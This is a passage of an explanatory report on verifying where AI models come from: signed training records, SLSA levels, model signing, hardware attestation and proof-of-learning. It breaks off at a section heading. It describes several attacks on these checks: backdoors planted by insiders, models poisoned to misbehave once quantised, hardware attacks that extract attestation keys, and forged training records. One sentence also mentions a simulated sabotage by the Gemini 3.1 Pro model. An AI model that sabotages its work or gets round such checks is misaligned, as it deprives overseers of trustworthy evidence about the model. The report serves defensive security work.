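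Even a perfect summary would leave most of the ministry's questions unanswered. CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data* explains that the template calls for narrative instead of technical detail to protect trade secrets. Slaughter and May's *Just in time EU AI Office publishes template for summarising GPAI training* adds that the template requires less information about licensed data, and that providers may disclose more than the minimum.

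| Subject | EU summary | What the ministry needs |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | Description of sources, crawlers and websites | Addresses, dates and a hash for each portion |
| Licensed data | Limited disclosure | Supplier, its own sources and a signed hash of each delivery |
| Contractors' work | No detail on individual workers | Worker codes, instructions and reviewers |
| Generated text | General details | Every model that wrote, graded or scored, with versions and prompts |
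| Filters | Steps on copyright and illegal content | Filter versions, test results, and hashes before and after |
| Write access | Nothing | Who could add or remove material, and who approved each change |

Some of the right-hand column should stay private, because details of the filters would help an attacker get past them. The company could show the full record to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement and give the ministry only the root. If the company made no commitment before training, it can still hash its current data, but that hash would only expose changes made afterwards.

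## Signing and logging each step from code to released weights

Even if the company committed to its training data in advance, the ministry would still need to know what happened to the data afterwards. Pre-training, post-training and quantisation each turned some files into others. Building software does the same, and software companies have standard methods of recording the process. Google proposed in 2023 that AI developers use these methods, treating a training run as a build and the training data as a dependency (an outside component that goes into the build).

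### How the frameworks fit together

The basic unit is a statement in the in-toto format. The *Statement layer specification* requires a subject (one or more files with their hashes) and a label for the type of claim the signer is making about them. For a fine-tuning job, the claim might cover who ran it, which files went in and what settings they used. Verification software matches files by hash and treats names as optional, so the statements link into a chain. The hash of the pre-trained model should reappear among the inputs to post-training. If an input's hash doesn't match the output of any recorded step, someone has to explain where the file came from.

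SLSA specifies what a statement about a build should contain and how hard it should be to forge. Sigstore is a free public service that signs statements and publishes the signatures in a transparency log, a public record that can be added to but not altered without detection. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the datasets, models, code and tools that went into a system. SLSA compares a software bill of materials to the ingredients label on food, and its own rules to the hygiene standards that make the label credible.

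*Attesting LLM Pipelines* also proposes that the bill of materials cover whether a model's files contain custom code, what malware scans found and which permissions the model needs. Mihai Maruseac, who leads the AI working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) and works on security at OpenAI, wants software to compile these lists automatically from signed statements. Otherwise, he explains in OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026), people have to search through spreadsheets after training.

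*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes how a buyer should treat all these claims. The developer signs a claim, and the buyer decides whether to trust that signer and stops trusting one who turns out to have lied. This works for claims that somebody will eventually check, such as a benchmark score. It works less well for a claim that the developer trained only on the declared data, because a well-hidden backdoor might never be found.

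### What the SLSA levels require

The current version of SLSA, 1.2, came out on 24 November 2025. Its Build track covers how source files become a product, and its Source track covers how people change the source files.

| Level | Requirement | What the buyer gains |
|---|---|---|
| Build 1 | A record of how the build ran | Fewer honest mistakes |
| Build 2 | A hosted build service writes and signs the record | Protection against tampering after the build |
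| Build 3 | The service isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from the build's own code | Protection against tampering during the build |
| Source 1 | Version control | Certainty about which version went in |
| Source 2 | A permanent history and a signed record of each change | Knowledge of who changed what, and when |
| Source 3 | Continuous enforcement of the organisation's own rules | Evidence that nobody skipped a required check |
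| Source 4 | Two trusted people agree to every change | Protection against one person acting alone |

A company that advertises "SLSA compliance" might mean only Build 1, and SLSA's overview of the Build track, *Build*, describes a Build 1 record as trivial to forge. The ministry should therefore ask which track and level the company means and who assessed it. A company may assess its own build service, but it should then publish its evidence. If it hires an outside auditor instead, it may keep the evidence private.

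Four administrators can alter the invented company's approval system. Under a rule in Source 3, if one of them switches off a control, makes a change and switches the control back on, the company must treat the control as starting again from that point. The ministry can ask how long two-person review has been in force without a break.

SLSA also warns against exceptions, such as letting staff change documentation without review, because an attacker can disguise a harmful file as documentation. For AI agents, there is no longer much difference between documentation and code, because agents take instructions from text files with names like AGENTS.md. A change to what looks like a help page can therefore change what an agent does to the training code.

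Google argued that SLSA needed no special extension for AI, but its ready-made solution was for training that does not need AI chips. Frontier training needs thousands of them and runs for weeks. Under Build 3, nobody outside the build service may influence a build except through settings that appear in the record. An engineer who feeds in new data halfway through a run would break that rule. To avoid this, the team could end the step at the last checkpoint whenever somebody intervenes, and start a new step with its own record.

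### Signing a model, step by step

A released model is usually a folder containing several files of weights, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. OpenSSF's method works as follows when a developer uses it with Sigstore:

1. The signing tool hashes every file. It can hash sections of a very large file separately, so that many processors share the work.
2. It writes all the hashes into one list, the manifest.
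3. The training system proves its identity to Sigstore and receives a certificate that expires shortly afterwards.
4. The tool signs the manifest, and Sigstore enters the signature and certificate in its transparency log.
5. The ministry downloads the folder and checks that the signature is in the log and belongs to the identity it expected.
6. It hashes the files on its own disk and compares them with the manifest. If any of them differs, it does not load the model.

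The single manifest prevents an attacker from combining, for example, new weights with an old configuration file, even if both have valid signatures. The signature is a separate file, so the method works for any type of model. A developer that doesn't use Sigstore can sign with its own keys or certificates (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*).

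For step 5, the ministry needs to know in advance whose signature to expect, because anybody can sign a model. Maruseac points out that several accounts on Hugging Face offer Llama models and only one of them is Meta's. A signature from one of the others could still be valid. The ministry should have the company write the correct identity into the contract. It should also avoid getting the certificate and the model from the same place. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells customers to download the company's certificate from the catalogue service that supplies the model, and an attacker who controlled that service could replace both.

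The log helps the company detect signatures it never meant to make. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives the example of a rogue insider who releases a model in the company's name. The insider may manage to sign the model, but the signature then appears in the public log, where the company can spot the unplanned release. Altering an old entry would change the log's root hash, as with the tree of document hashes that commits a company to its data. The log's operator could still try to show different versions to different people. Sigstore's *Rekor v2* describes a redesign with built-in witnesses, outside parties who confirm that entries have only been added to the log, not changed or removed.

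This helps only if somebody watches the log, but an insider who slips an altered model into a planned release leaves an entry that looks normal. A frontier company may also not want rivals to see each time it signs a checkpoint. It can run a private log, but the ministry would then depend on the company to keep that log honestly, unless outside witnesses check it.

### When to sign

CoSAI advises developers to sign models as early as possible, because an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and its publication. NVIDIA signs its models just before publishing them. If the invented company did the same, any of the 15 people who can overwrite a saved checkpoint could alter the model before it was signed, and the signature would cover the altered version. The company would do better to sign each checkpoint as the training program saves it, and to check the signature every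 time a run resumes.

Frequent checks take time, though less than they used to. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that a conventional processor takes up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion weights. Their system hashes a model on the AI chips as the model loads, and was up to 269 times as fast as a conventional processor in their tests. It can also hash each layer separately, so if an engineer claims to have retrained only the last few layers, an auditor can confirm that the others have not changed.

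### A provenance record and the check that rejects it

Suppose that the invented company fine-tunes its model on old supply reports for the ministry. A simplified SLSA record of the job might look like this, with shortened hashes:

```
subject               logistics-model-2    9c41
buildType             fine-tuning
externalParameters    passes over data: 1, learning rate: 0.00001
resolvedDependencies  base-model           51ae
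                      supply-reports       77b0
                      training-code        e2d9
builder               training-cluster-B
startedOn             2 November 2026, 09:00
finishedOn            2 November 2026, 21:40
```

The cluster signs the record. The ministry can confirm that 9c41 is the file it received and that 51ae is the base model it had already examined. To learn whether the list of inputs is complete, it needs a second source, such as the storage system's own log of the files it supplied to the job. The comparison takes a few lines of code:

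```
declared = {"51ae", "77b0", "e2d9"}           # inputs in the record
read     = {"51ae", "77b0", "e2d9", "c08f"}   # files the storage system supplied
undeclared = read - declared
print("reject" if undeclared else "accept", undeclared)

reject {'c08f'}
```

The training job read a file, c08f, that the record omits, so the check rejects the model. The file may be harmless, perhaps a list of place names, but the company has to identify it and issue a corrected record.

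SLSA does not require this check. Build 3, the highest Build level, requires the settings in the record to be complete, but the list of files that the job fetched only has to be a "best effort". A company could therefore train on an undeclared dataset and still reach Build 3. In *Supply Chain Robots, Electric Sheep, and SLSA*, Smith (2025), a developer at the software company SAS, hopes that a future level will require the full list. Until then, the ministry would have to put that requirement in its contract and ask that the people who run the training have no control over the storage log.

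An insider could still get past the check, because every hash would match if they hid poisoned examples in the supply reports before the company declared those reports, or wrote training code that generates the examples.

An attacker might also remove a record. A model that has gone through many steps can accumulate dozens of signed statements, and OpenSSF wants version 2 of its format to combine them in one file. Maruseac says an early proposal, with one statement per line, is flawed because somebody could delete a line. The remaining signatures would still be valid, even if the deleted line recorded a failed safety test. The ministry can protect itself by listing the statements it expects and treating a missing one as a failure.

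Quantising the model creates another gap, because the compressed file has a new hash. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes a signed record that links the compressed file to the original and gives the rounding error in each layer. An unusually large error could indicate tampering. Sharif cites research in which attackers made models that behaved well at full precision and badly once quantised, with a success rate of 88.7%.

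The proposal also covers customers who buy a service and never hold the file. The provider would sign every answer together with the hash of the weights that produced it, so the ministry could see when the provider switched models. But the provider's own system would insert that hash, so the ministry would need some reason to trust that system. Sharif's text is not an agreed internet standard but an individual draft, due to expire in October 2026.

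### Who signs what in 2026

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and was the first major model hub to do so. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of the signing tool, released on 4 April. NVIDIA's signature on the catalogue's version of Meta's Llama 3.1 supports the identity claim but not the origin claim.

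The Coalition for Secure AI's guidance, approved on 29 September 2025, describes three levels of maturity. A company first signs its models, then links each signature to those of the parent models and other dependencies, and finally adds detailed statements about the training process that software can check against a buyer's rules. NVIDIA's public description of its catalogue fits the first level. Version 1.1 of the signing tool, released in October 2025, added support for keys stored on security devices. By July 2026, according to Maruseac, the model-sharing site Kaggle was signing models as users uploaded them. He hoped that PyTorch and other common AI software would one day refuse to load a model whose signature fails verification.

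No frontier developer appears to publish signed provenance for its training runs. In July 2026 Maruseac still described such records as part of an ideal future, perhaps a few years away. *Safety cases we can check together*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that frontier models' names do not even include a published hash. Companies may well keep signed records internally, but outsiders have system cards and training-data summaries, which describe the work in prose.

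The 2026 paper *Attesting LLM Pipelines* describes a gate that a model must pass before an organisation trains it further or uses it. The gate checks signed claims about the model, scans its files, and then allows, quarantines or blocks it. In the paper's example, a team downloads an unsigned model from a public site, in a file format that can run hidden code when the model loads. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing. If a test in an isolated environment shows suspicious activity, the gate blocks the model.

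The paper proposes ways to measure the gate's coverage, speed and false alarms, but does not yet report results. It also acknowledges that such checks cannot fully detect backdoors. If the hypothetical ministry demanded a signed training record, its gate would probably quarantine every frontier model on the market. That might still be useful, because the ministry could use the list of missing claims to decide what to ask for in negotiations.

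### When a trusted person signs the backdoor

The XZ Utils attack of 2024 shows that software with genuine signatures can still be malicious. XZ Utils is a free file-compression package included in most Linux systems, and for years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. In 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful improvements. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same attacker, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control. Jia Tan became a maintainer, and in February and March 2024 released two versions with a backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on many Linux servers.

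Jia Tan signed both releases. The signatures were valid and correctly identified the maintainer who had made them. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor only because logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. By then the backdoor had reached several test versions of Linux, but few systems in everyday use.

Better records would have made this attack harder. Jia Tan hid the harmful code in test files in the project's public repository, but put a script needed to activate it only in the release package. A Build 2 service that made the package directly from the repository would have left the script out. However, Jia Tan could also change the repository, and could have put the script there, though somebody would have been more likely to notice it. The service would then have built the backdoor into the package and signed an accurate record of the build.

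Source 4 would have required a second person to approve the change. The SLSA specification states that it does not address two trusted people who collude, a reviewer who approves without looking, or an attacker who makes a harmful change look harmless. The XZ test files suited that last method because they were compressed data, which nobody can read by eye. Source 4 calls for changes to be shown in a readable form where possible, but a change to the weights has no readable form.

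An AI company could identify an attacker more easily than XZ Utils could. The 75 people in the invented case have passed vetting under their real names, whereas nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. Signed records would lead investigators to whoever added the poisoned data. SLSA relies on this to deter employees who could lose their jobs, but it would do less to deter an agent who plans to leave the country. However, a backdoor in the weights could be harder to detect than the one in XZ Utils, because it need not cause a delay like the one Freund noticed.

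The records become much more useful once someone has found a problem. Maruseac describes a tool called GUAC, which collects signed statements and can list every model that depends on a given dataset. A company that discovered a poisoned dataset could use the list to quickly warn the affected customers.

### Comparison with accredited foundries

The Pentagon accredits chip makers by checking their people and premises before work begins, while these frameworks mostly record the work. They suit a company with staff in four countries because they do not depend on anyone's nationality. But the company still chooses which staff to trust, and SLSA offers no direct protection against a company that deliberately makes a harmful product. The costs and insider risks in the table are judgements based on how each system works.

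| | Model signing with Sigstore | SLSA | AI bill of materials | Foundry accreditation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it certifies | The files come from this identity and nobody has altered them since | How a build ran and how people changed the source | What went into the system | The maker's people, premises and processes |
| Who certifies it | The developer or publisher | The build and source-control systems, which the company or an auditor assesses | Usually the developer | A US government agency |
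| How often | Every release, ideally every checkpoint | Every build and every change to the source | Every version | Once, with a yearly review |
| Cost | Low: free software and some computing time | Moderate to high: Build 3 usually means reworking the build service | Low if software compiles it, higher by hand | High: clearances and secure premises |
| Does a foreign workforce matter? | No | No, the company decides whom to trust | No | Yes, staff need clearances |
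| What an authorised insider can still do | Alter the model before signing | Deceive a reviewer or collude with one | Leave an input off the list | Misuse the access that comes with a clearance |

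## Securing the machines and having hardware vouch for the record

In the hypothetical fine-tuning job on supply reports, the training cluster signed its own record, so anyone who controlled the cluster could have made it sign a false one. Remote attestation partly solves this problem. Chip makers build a signing key into the processor, which uses it to sign a report of the software the machine started with.

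### How a chip reports on its machine

Suppose that the ministry wants to confirm that a machine is running the approved training software. In simplified form, it would work like this:

1. During manufacture, the chip maker puts a secret key into the chip and certifies the matching public key. The machine's owner should have no way to read the secret key.
2. When the machine starts, the chip hashes the firmware (the basic software that controls the hardware) before running it. The firmware hashes the operating system before starting it, and the operating system does the same for the training software. The chip folds each hash into a running total, the measurement.
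3. The ministry sends the machine a challenge, which is a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip signs a report containing the measurement and the random number.
5. The ministry's software checks the signature, the certificate and the random number. It then compares the measurement with the value that the approved software should give.

With invented, shortened hashes, the running total might grow like this:

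```
start                                            00
firmware            hash(00, firmware)           3f
operating system    hash(3f, operating system)   a8
training software   hash(a8, training software)  6d
```

If an administrator installs an altered operating system, the third line no longer gives a8 and the machine cannot report 6d. The altered system can't restore the total, because software can only add to it. The challenge stops the administrator from reusing a report the machine signed before the alteration.

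The ministry also needs a trustworthy source for the expected value. *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) describes how a small software company does this for a journal app that sends work to a machine in Microsoft's cloud. The open-source app on the customer's device contains the expected values, so the company can't change them without visibly releasing a new version. If any check fails, the app sends nothing. Such care seems unusual. According to NEAR AI (2026), which sells attested AI services, the company that runs the machines usually also checks the evidence, and the customer has to accept the result. NEAR AI added Intel as an outside verifier in August 2026.

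### Keeping the machine's owner out

A correct measurement shows what the machine started with, but an administrator might still read or change its memory later. A trusted execution environment makes this harder by isolating a computation from the machine's owner. It is part of the processor and can report what code it runs. *πCreds* (2026) explains that the current versions from Intel (TDX) and AMD (SEV-SNP) protect a whole virtual machine, so existing software can run inside them unmodified.

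The measurement omits a model's weights because the server reads them from disk after start-up, according to Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models in such environments. Tinfoil therefore computes a single root hash for the weights, using the same kind of hash tree that can commit a company to its training data. It puts the root into the measured start-up settings, together with a part of the operating system that checks every block of data it reads from the disk and returns an error if a block doesn't match. A training job could treat its dataset the same way, since the dataset need not change during the run. Checkpoints are new files, so the attested software would have to hash and sign each one as it wrote it.

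Most of the work in frontier training happens on accelerators, the specialised AI chips attached to an ordinary processor. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, set out what these chips would need to withstand the most capable states:

- an identity key from the factory, in storage that the host computer cannot reach
- firmware that the chip accepts only with the manufacturer's signature, even if an attacker controls the host
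- memory that the accelerator itself can close to the host
- mutual checks between accelerators before they exchange data, and encryption on the links between them
- tamper protection for the parts of the chip where data is unencrypted

They judge that current commercial chips fall short. In NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, for example, memory isolation and code verification depend on the ordinary processor's trusted execution environment, so a weakness there can undermine the accelerator too. Chip makers need years to add such features and must do so before finalising a design. An AI company that buys accelerators in bulk may have some influence over the next generation, but the ministry will probably have none. The draft standard also tells companies to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, for instance by checking that the chips reject unsigned firmware. An attacker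 who altered the chip during manufacture could bypass all of these protections.

### Two systems built for training

In *Atlas*, Intel researchers Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) connect attestation to the signed records that developers keep of each training step. They assume that both the company running the machines and the model's developer may be dishonest. Their software runs each job inside a trusted execution environment and hashes every file that enters or leaves the job. When the job ends, the software signs a record with a key generated inside that environment. Each record contains the hashes of its inputs' records, which links the records into a chain. A transparency log stores them all.

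A verifier first checks that the expected parties signed the records and that the files' hashes match. It then checks the hardware's evidence about the machine and the job, and finally traces the model's history back as far as the buyer's rules require. These checks would have exposed Gemini 3.1 Pro's simulated sabotage, provided the substituted file's hash went into the record.

The team tested Atlas while fine-tuning BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards, and a BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. The reranker job used Intel processors and base models with about 2 billion weights. In preliminary tests, Atlas added less than 8% to training time, mostly from writing the records. Storing earlier results cut verification time by up to half.

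*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes AICert, an older proof of concept from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, and the startup Mithril Security. AICert uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a component in most servers that stores measurements and keys. The TPM measures the machine's software and then ties the fine-tuning instructions and data to the resulting weights. AICert worked only for fine-tuning on Microsoft's Azure cloud with public data, and no third party had audited it. It also used a virtual TPM, which Microsoft provides as software, so a verifier would have to trust Microsoft as well as the hardware.

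Aguirre and Millet write that a verifier could use AICert to confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors. That claim is too strong, and they list detecting poisoned data and models as unfinished work. Neither system would detect data that an insider poisoned before the company approved the dataset, and signed records wouldn't either.

Both systems are far from the scale of a frontier run. Suppose the invented company used 20,000 accelerators for 60 days. NVIDIA's newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, puts 72 accelerators and 36 ordinary processors in a rack and extends the protection across all of them. The company would need 278 of these racks, with about 30,000 chips to attest, plus the switches that connect them. At the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) in June, an NVIDIA talk still described it as a challenge to attest a single rack as one trusted system. Chips also fail during long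 runs, and each replacement would have to pass the checks before joining.

An 8% overhead would add nearly five days to the run, but there is little reason to expect the same figure at that scale, because Atlas did not have to encrypt traffic among thousands of accelerators. Spoczynski and colleagues say that support for attesting accelerators was still a gap when they built Atlas. No developer appears to have published an attested frontier training run. The ministry could more realistically ask for attestation of the last rounds of post-training, which use fewer machines.

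### The attacks of 2025

All this evidence depends on the keys inside the chips staying secret. In 2025 two groups of researchers broke the protection with cheap equipment and physical access to a server. Both used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and its memory.

A team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built the first attack, Battering RAM. KU Leuven reports that the board cost less than €50 and let the team extract protected data from Intel and AMD servers. The second attack, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), came from a team mainly at Georgia Tech and Purdue University. It worked on newer servers and used equipment costing under $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000. The team extracted the key used to authenticate an Intel machine's attestation reports while the machine still had a fully trusted status.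 They could then sign false reports for software running without any protection. They also passed the check for accelerators while running the work unprotected, by presenting an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. On AMD servers, they extracted signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both attacks to the same weakness. When the processors encrypt memory, identical data in the same place always looks the same, which gives an observer patterns to exploit. Older Intel chips for personal computers avoided this weakness but could protect only 512 megabytes, and changing the encryption method helped Intel extend the protection to a terabyte. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a software update cannot fix the chips already in use.

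The chip makers don't regard this as a failure of their products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks are outside the scope of the company's protections. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD took the same position and planned no countermeasures. It also found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research, but that offers little reassurance because KU Leuven warns that Battering RAM leaves no trace.

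How much these attacks matter to the ministry depends on whom it suspects. A researcher in another country who only has a login cannot fit a circuit board into a server, so attestation still limits what most of the company's 1,000 people could do unnoticed. A maintenance technician might be able to fit one, and a company that owned the data centre and wanted to deceive its customer would have as much time as it needed. The customer therefore still has to trust the machine's operator not to attack the hardware physically, even though attestation is meant to remove the need for that trust.

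Chuang and colleagues describe two partial remedies, checking that a machine is in a known cloud data centre or accepting reports only from particular processors known to be in secure places. The ministry could have an inspector list the processors in the training hall and reject reports from any others. But the inspector would also need evidence that nobody had opened the servers since, such as seals and entry records. This would involve much of what the Pentagon does when it accredits a chip factory.

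*πCreds* also cites research on software attacks. In one case, attackers forged AMD attestations, and in another, a malicious host gained access to environments that Intel's chips were supposed to protect. Chipmakers can often fix such flaws with new firmware, so the journal app rejects any processor whose firmware is below a minimum version.

### Firmware, management networks and suppliers

Most servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff restart the server, update its firmware and monitor it remotely. These controllers share a management network. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) warns that an intruder on that network could spread across a whole training cluster, and that the most widely used security standards were not written with such clusters in mind. It recommends isolating the management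 network, giving it the highest level of protection and vetting firmware suppliers. It also recommends strong integrity and access controls for checkpoint storage.

The invented company counted 15 people who could overwrite a checkpoint. If it counted only those with permission in the storage system, it may have missed administrators who could reach the same machines through the management network.

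The SL5 draft would put every system that directly handles weights in a "weight enclave", an isolated network inside one building. Only tested and signed code could run there, and nobody could write and run code interactively. People without the strictest vetting would need an escort, and two authorised people would have to be present at all times. Staff in other countries could still work on the company's wider secure network from offices built to the same physical standard. But enclaves in different buildings could not connect to each other, so anything as large as a set of weights would have to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this might make it impossible to spread one training run over several sites. Their group hopes to make this level of security achievable by 2028 or 2029.

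For suppliers, the draft calls for an inventory ranked by importance, inspection for counterfeit parts, and contracts that pass the same requirements on to subcontractors. It requires encrypted links between two sites to use encryption devices from two manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. It suggests the Trusted Foundry programme could help with some components if the government cooperates.

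The hardest supplier to check may be the one that writes the firmware. Firmware runs the memory isolation, the encryption and the attestation itself, and a chip accepts any firmware the manufacturer has signed. An insider at the manufacturer could therefore plant a backdoor in an accelerator's firmware, as Jia Tan did in XZ Utils. The ministry could ask for the expected firmware measurements and an independent review of the code, but so few companies make AI chips that buyers have little power to insist on either.

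### Digital escorts

A 2025 case shows how badly supervision of remote administrators can work. The Pentagon requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents, but Microsoft relied on a worldwide workforce to maintain its cloud. The news organisation ProPublica found that Microsoft had staffing companies hire "digital escorts", US-based workers with security clearances who took direction from engineers overseas. An engineer would briefly describe a job, such as updating a firewall or installing a bug fix, and the escort would carry it out.

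Some of the engineers were in China, and the arrangement lasted nearly a decade. The escorts often lacked the expertise to judge the engineers' work. Microsoft says it told the Pentagon about the programme and trained the escorts to protect sensitive data. Senior officials said they had not known about it, and ProPublica obtained a 2025 security plan in which Microsoft mentioned neither its operations in China nor any foreign engineers.

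The rules changed quickly after the story came out:

- In July 2025 Microsoft promised to stop using engineers in China to support Pentagon cloud systems.
- In September the Pentagon banned technology contractors from using staff in China on its systems. ProPublica reports that it also required companies to keep a digital record of maintenance by their foreign engineers.
- In December a new law told the secretary to bar individuals from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from direct or indirect access to Pentagon cloud systems. It required a briefing to Congress by 1 June 2026 and annual briefings for three years after that.

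Hegseth also ordered an investigation into whether any of the engineers had compromised national security, but the Pentagon did not respond when ProPublica asked about its status. Microsoft had used similar escorts in a cloud service for other parts of the government. It would not tell ProPublica whether it would keep using escorts or whether support would come from engineers in other foreign countries.

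The new rules address where the engineers are, but not whether their escorts understand the commands being run. An escort who does not understand a command cannot properly check it, whether the engineer is in Shanghai or Seattle. A ministry that accepts remote maintenance should ask for an escort who could have written the commands, and for a full record that another expert can review later. A trusted execution environment would also help, because an administrator could repair the machine without being able to read or change the job inside it.

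### Checking which model answers

If the ministry buys access to a service instead of the weights, attestation could show it which model answers its requests:

1. The company publishes the root hash of the weights, and the ministry's testers record the same hash in their evaluation.
2. The company loads the weights into a trusted execution environment, with the root hash in the measured settings.
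3. The ministry's software sends a challenge and compares the report with the expected values, including the root hash.
4. The report also contains a public key whose secret half exists only inside that environment. The ministry encrypts its request with this key, so the company cannot show a report from one machine and send the request to another.

Tinfoil uses this method for the weights it serves. The hash tree adds about 0.8% to the size of the stored files, and loading them takes about 80% longer when the server starts, but the model then runs at full speed. The method also works for secret weights. Customers can confirm that the model is the same every time, but they can't tell from the hash where it came from.

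In *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, Tsyrulnikov (2026) proposes a signed receipt as a lasting record. It ties the model's identity and the hashes of the request and answer to an attested machine. Under Sharif's proposal for signed answers, the ministry had to trust the provider's own system to insert the right hash. With an attested machine, the ministry could check which software inserted the hash.

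These checks have already caught a substitution. The public registry *Is private inference real yet?*, which tests several providers' attestations daily, reports that on 5 May 2026 a user's software requested the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1 and found that a Qwen model was answering.

NEAR AI, Phala and Venice also sell attested services. The Canadian developer Cohere began offering protected processing for its own models in September 2026. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that Cohere plans to publish the serving software so that independent auditors can examine it. On 25 November, OpenAI announced a pilot with a small group of business customers, but Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that it has given no date for general release. Cohere and OpenAI mainly promise that they cannot see customers' data, so a ministry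 would have to ask separately whether it could check the hash of the weights.

The early services have had serious problems. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, explains that a breached server at Phala was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, the model-serving program had an administrative function for updating weights that could also run code sent to it, and the company had not set a password. Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker got in through a second flaw and ran malicious code inside the protected environment. Volunteer reviewers had noticed the missing password in August but not the other flaws. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services. A matching measurement is therefore fairly weak evidence unless a competent reviewer has examined the code that produced it.

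Without hardware evidence, the ministry could still test a provider's model by comparing its answers with those from a copy the ministry trusts. *One Token Is Enough (2026)* describes a way to do this with only a few hundred tokens. The test collects one-token answers to chosen prompts and compares how often each answer appears in the two sets. However, a provider that recognised the test prompts could send them to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one.

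A cryptographic proof could remove the need to trust the hardware. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, in which the provider commits to a model and then proves that each answer came from it. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims for a proof that anyone could check on an ordinary processor. It would show that the provider holds a computation that produced the answer from the committed weights, hidden instructions and settings, with only small deviations. The proof must not reveal the weights or even the number of layers, and it has to work with the fast, slightly imprecise arithmetic that companies use. If it becomes practical, fitting a circuit board into the server would not help anyone fake the proof, because the proof does not depend on a secret inside the chip.

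## Checking that the recorded training produced these weights

Suppose the invented company gives a verifier everything it recorded: the root hash of its data, the training code and settings, the starting weights, and 1,000 checkpoints saved at equal intervals. The verifier has to decide whether running that code on that data produced the final weights. Attested hardware could provide evidence of this, but only while the keys inside the chips stay secret. Checking the calculation itself does not depend on those keys.

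The simplest check is to repeat the whole run, which would occupy the same 20,000 accelerators for another 60 days. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government doing this routinely would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined. Even a full repeat would normally produce slightly different weights from the original run.

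### Why identical runs give different numbers

Computers round after almost every operation on decimal numbers, so the order of additions affects the total. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds up to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but they add long lists of numbers in parallel, and each type of chip divides up the work differently. The order can change even between two runs on the same machine, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*.

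*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists several other causes. Some chips calculate a × b + c in one operation and round once, while others round twice. Apple's graphics chips treat extremely small numbers as zero, but NVIDIA's keep them by default. The same random seed produces different random numbers on different types of chip, and most training software feeds in the data in a different order if the number of machines changes. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so small differences build up.

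### Re-running segments within a tolerance

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed checking only parts of a run. They wanted to help owners prove that a stolen model was theirs, and to help developers check work they had outsourced. Their method works like this:

1. The developer saves regular checkpoints and records the settings and the data it used between them.
2. The verifier loads one checkpoint and repeats the training up to the next.
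3. It measures the distance between its own weights and the recorded ones, and accepts the segment if the distance is below a set tolerance.
4. To save time, it checks only the segments where the weights moved furthest, because a forged record is likely to contain sudden jumps.

Suppose a model has only two weights. If the recorded checkpoint is (3.00, 5.00) and the verifier gets (3.01, 4.98), the distance between them is about 0.022. The tolerance has to be larger than the distance between honest repeats, and much smaller than the distance between two models that the same procedure produced from different random seeds. The verifier measures both distances by experiment. If it sets the tolerance at 0.05, this segment passes.

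The weights (3.04, 5.00) also pass, even if an attacker chose them. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) makes the general point that a distance reduces all the weights to one number, so several different checkpoints can pass. In a model with hundreds of billions of weights, an attacker could alter only a few. Microsoft's edits to fewer than ten neurons might well fit within a tolerance.

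Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record would take at least as much computing as training the model. Within months, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) described how to forge one with less computing, by inventing the intermediate checkpoints and then altering the training data slightly so that each step appeared to follow from the last. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) found that this attack depended on a loose tolerance, which in one test let the model differ by 10% after 100 steps. A verifier could stop the attack by demanding more frequent checkpoints.

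However, Fang's team then developed attacks that needed even less computation and worked across different settings. One weakness was that the verifier checked the largest changes, so an attacker who knew this could arrange for it to check only honest segments. The team concluded that a provably secure version would require a better understanding of how training works.

### How many segments to re-run

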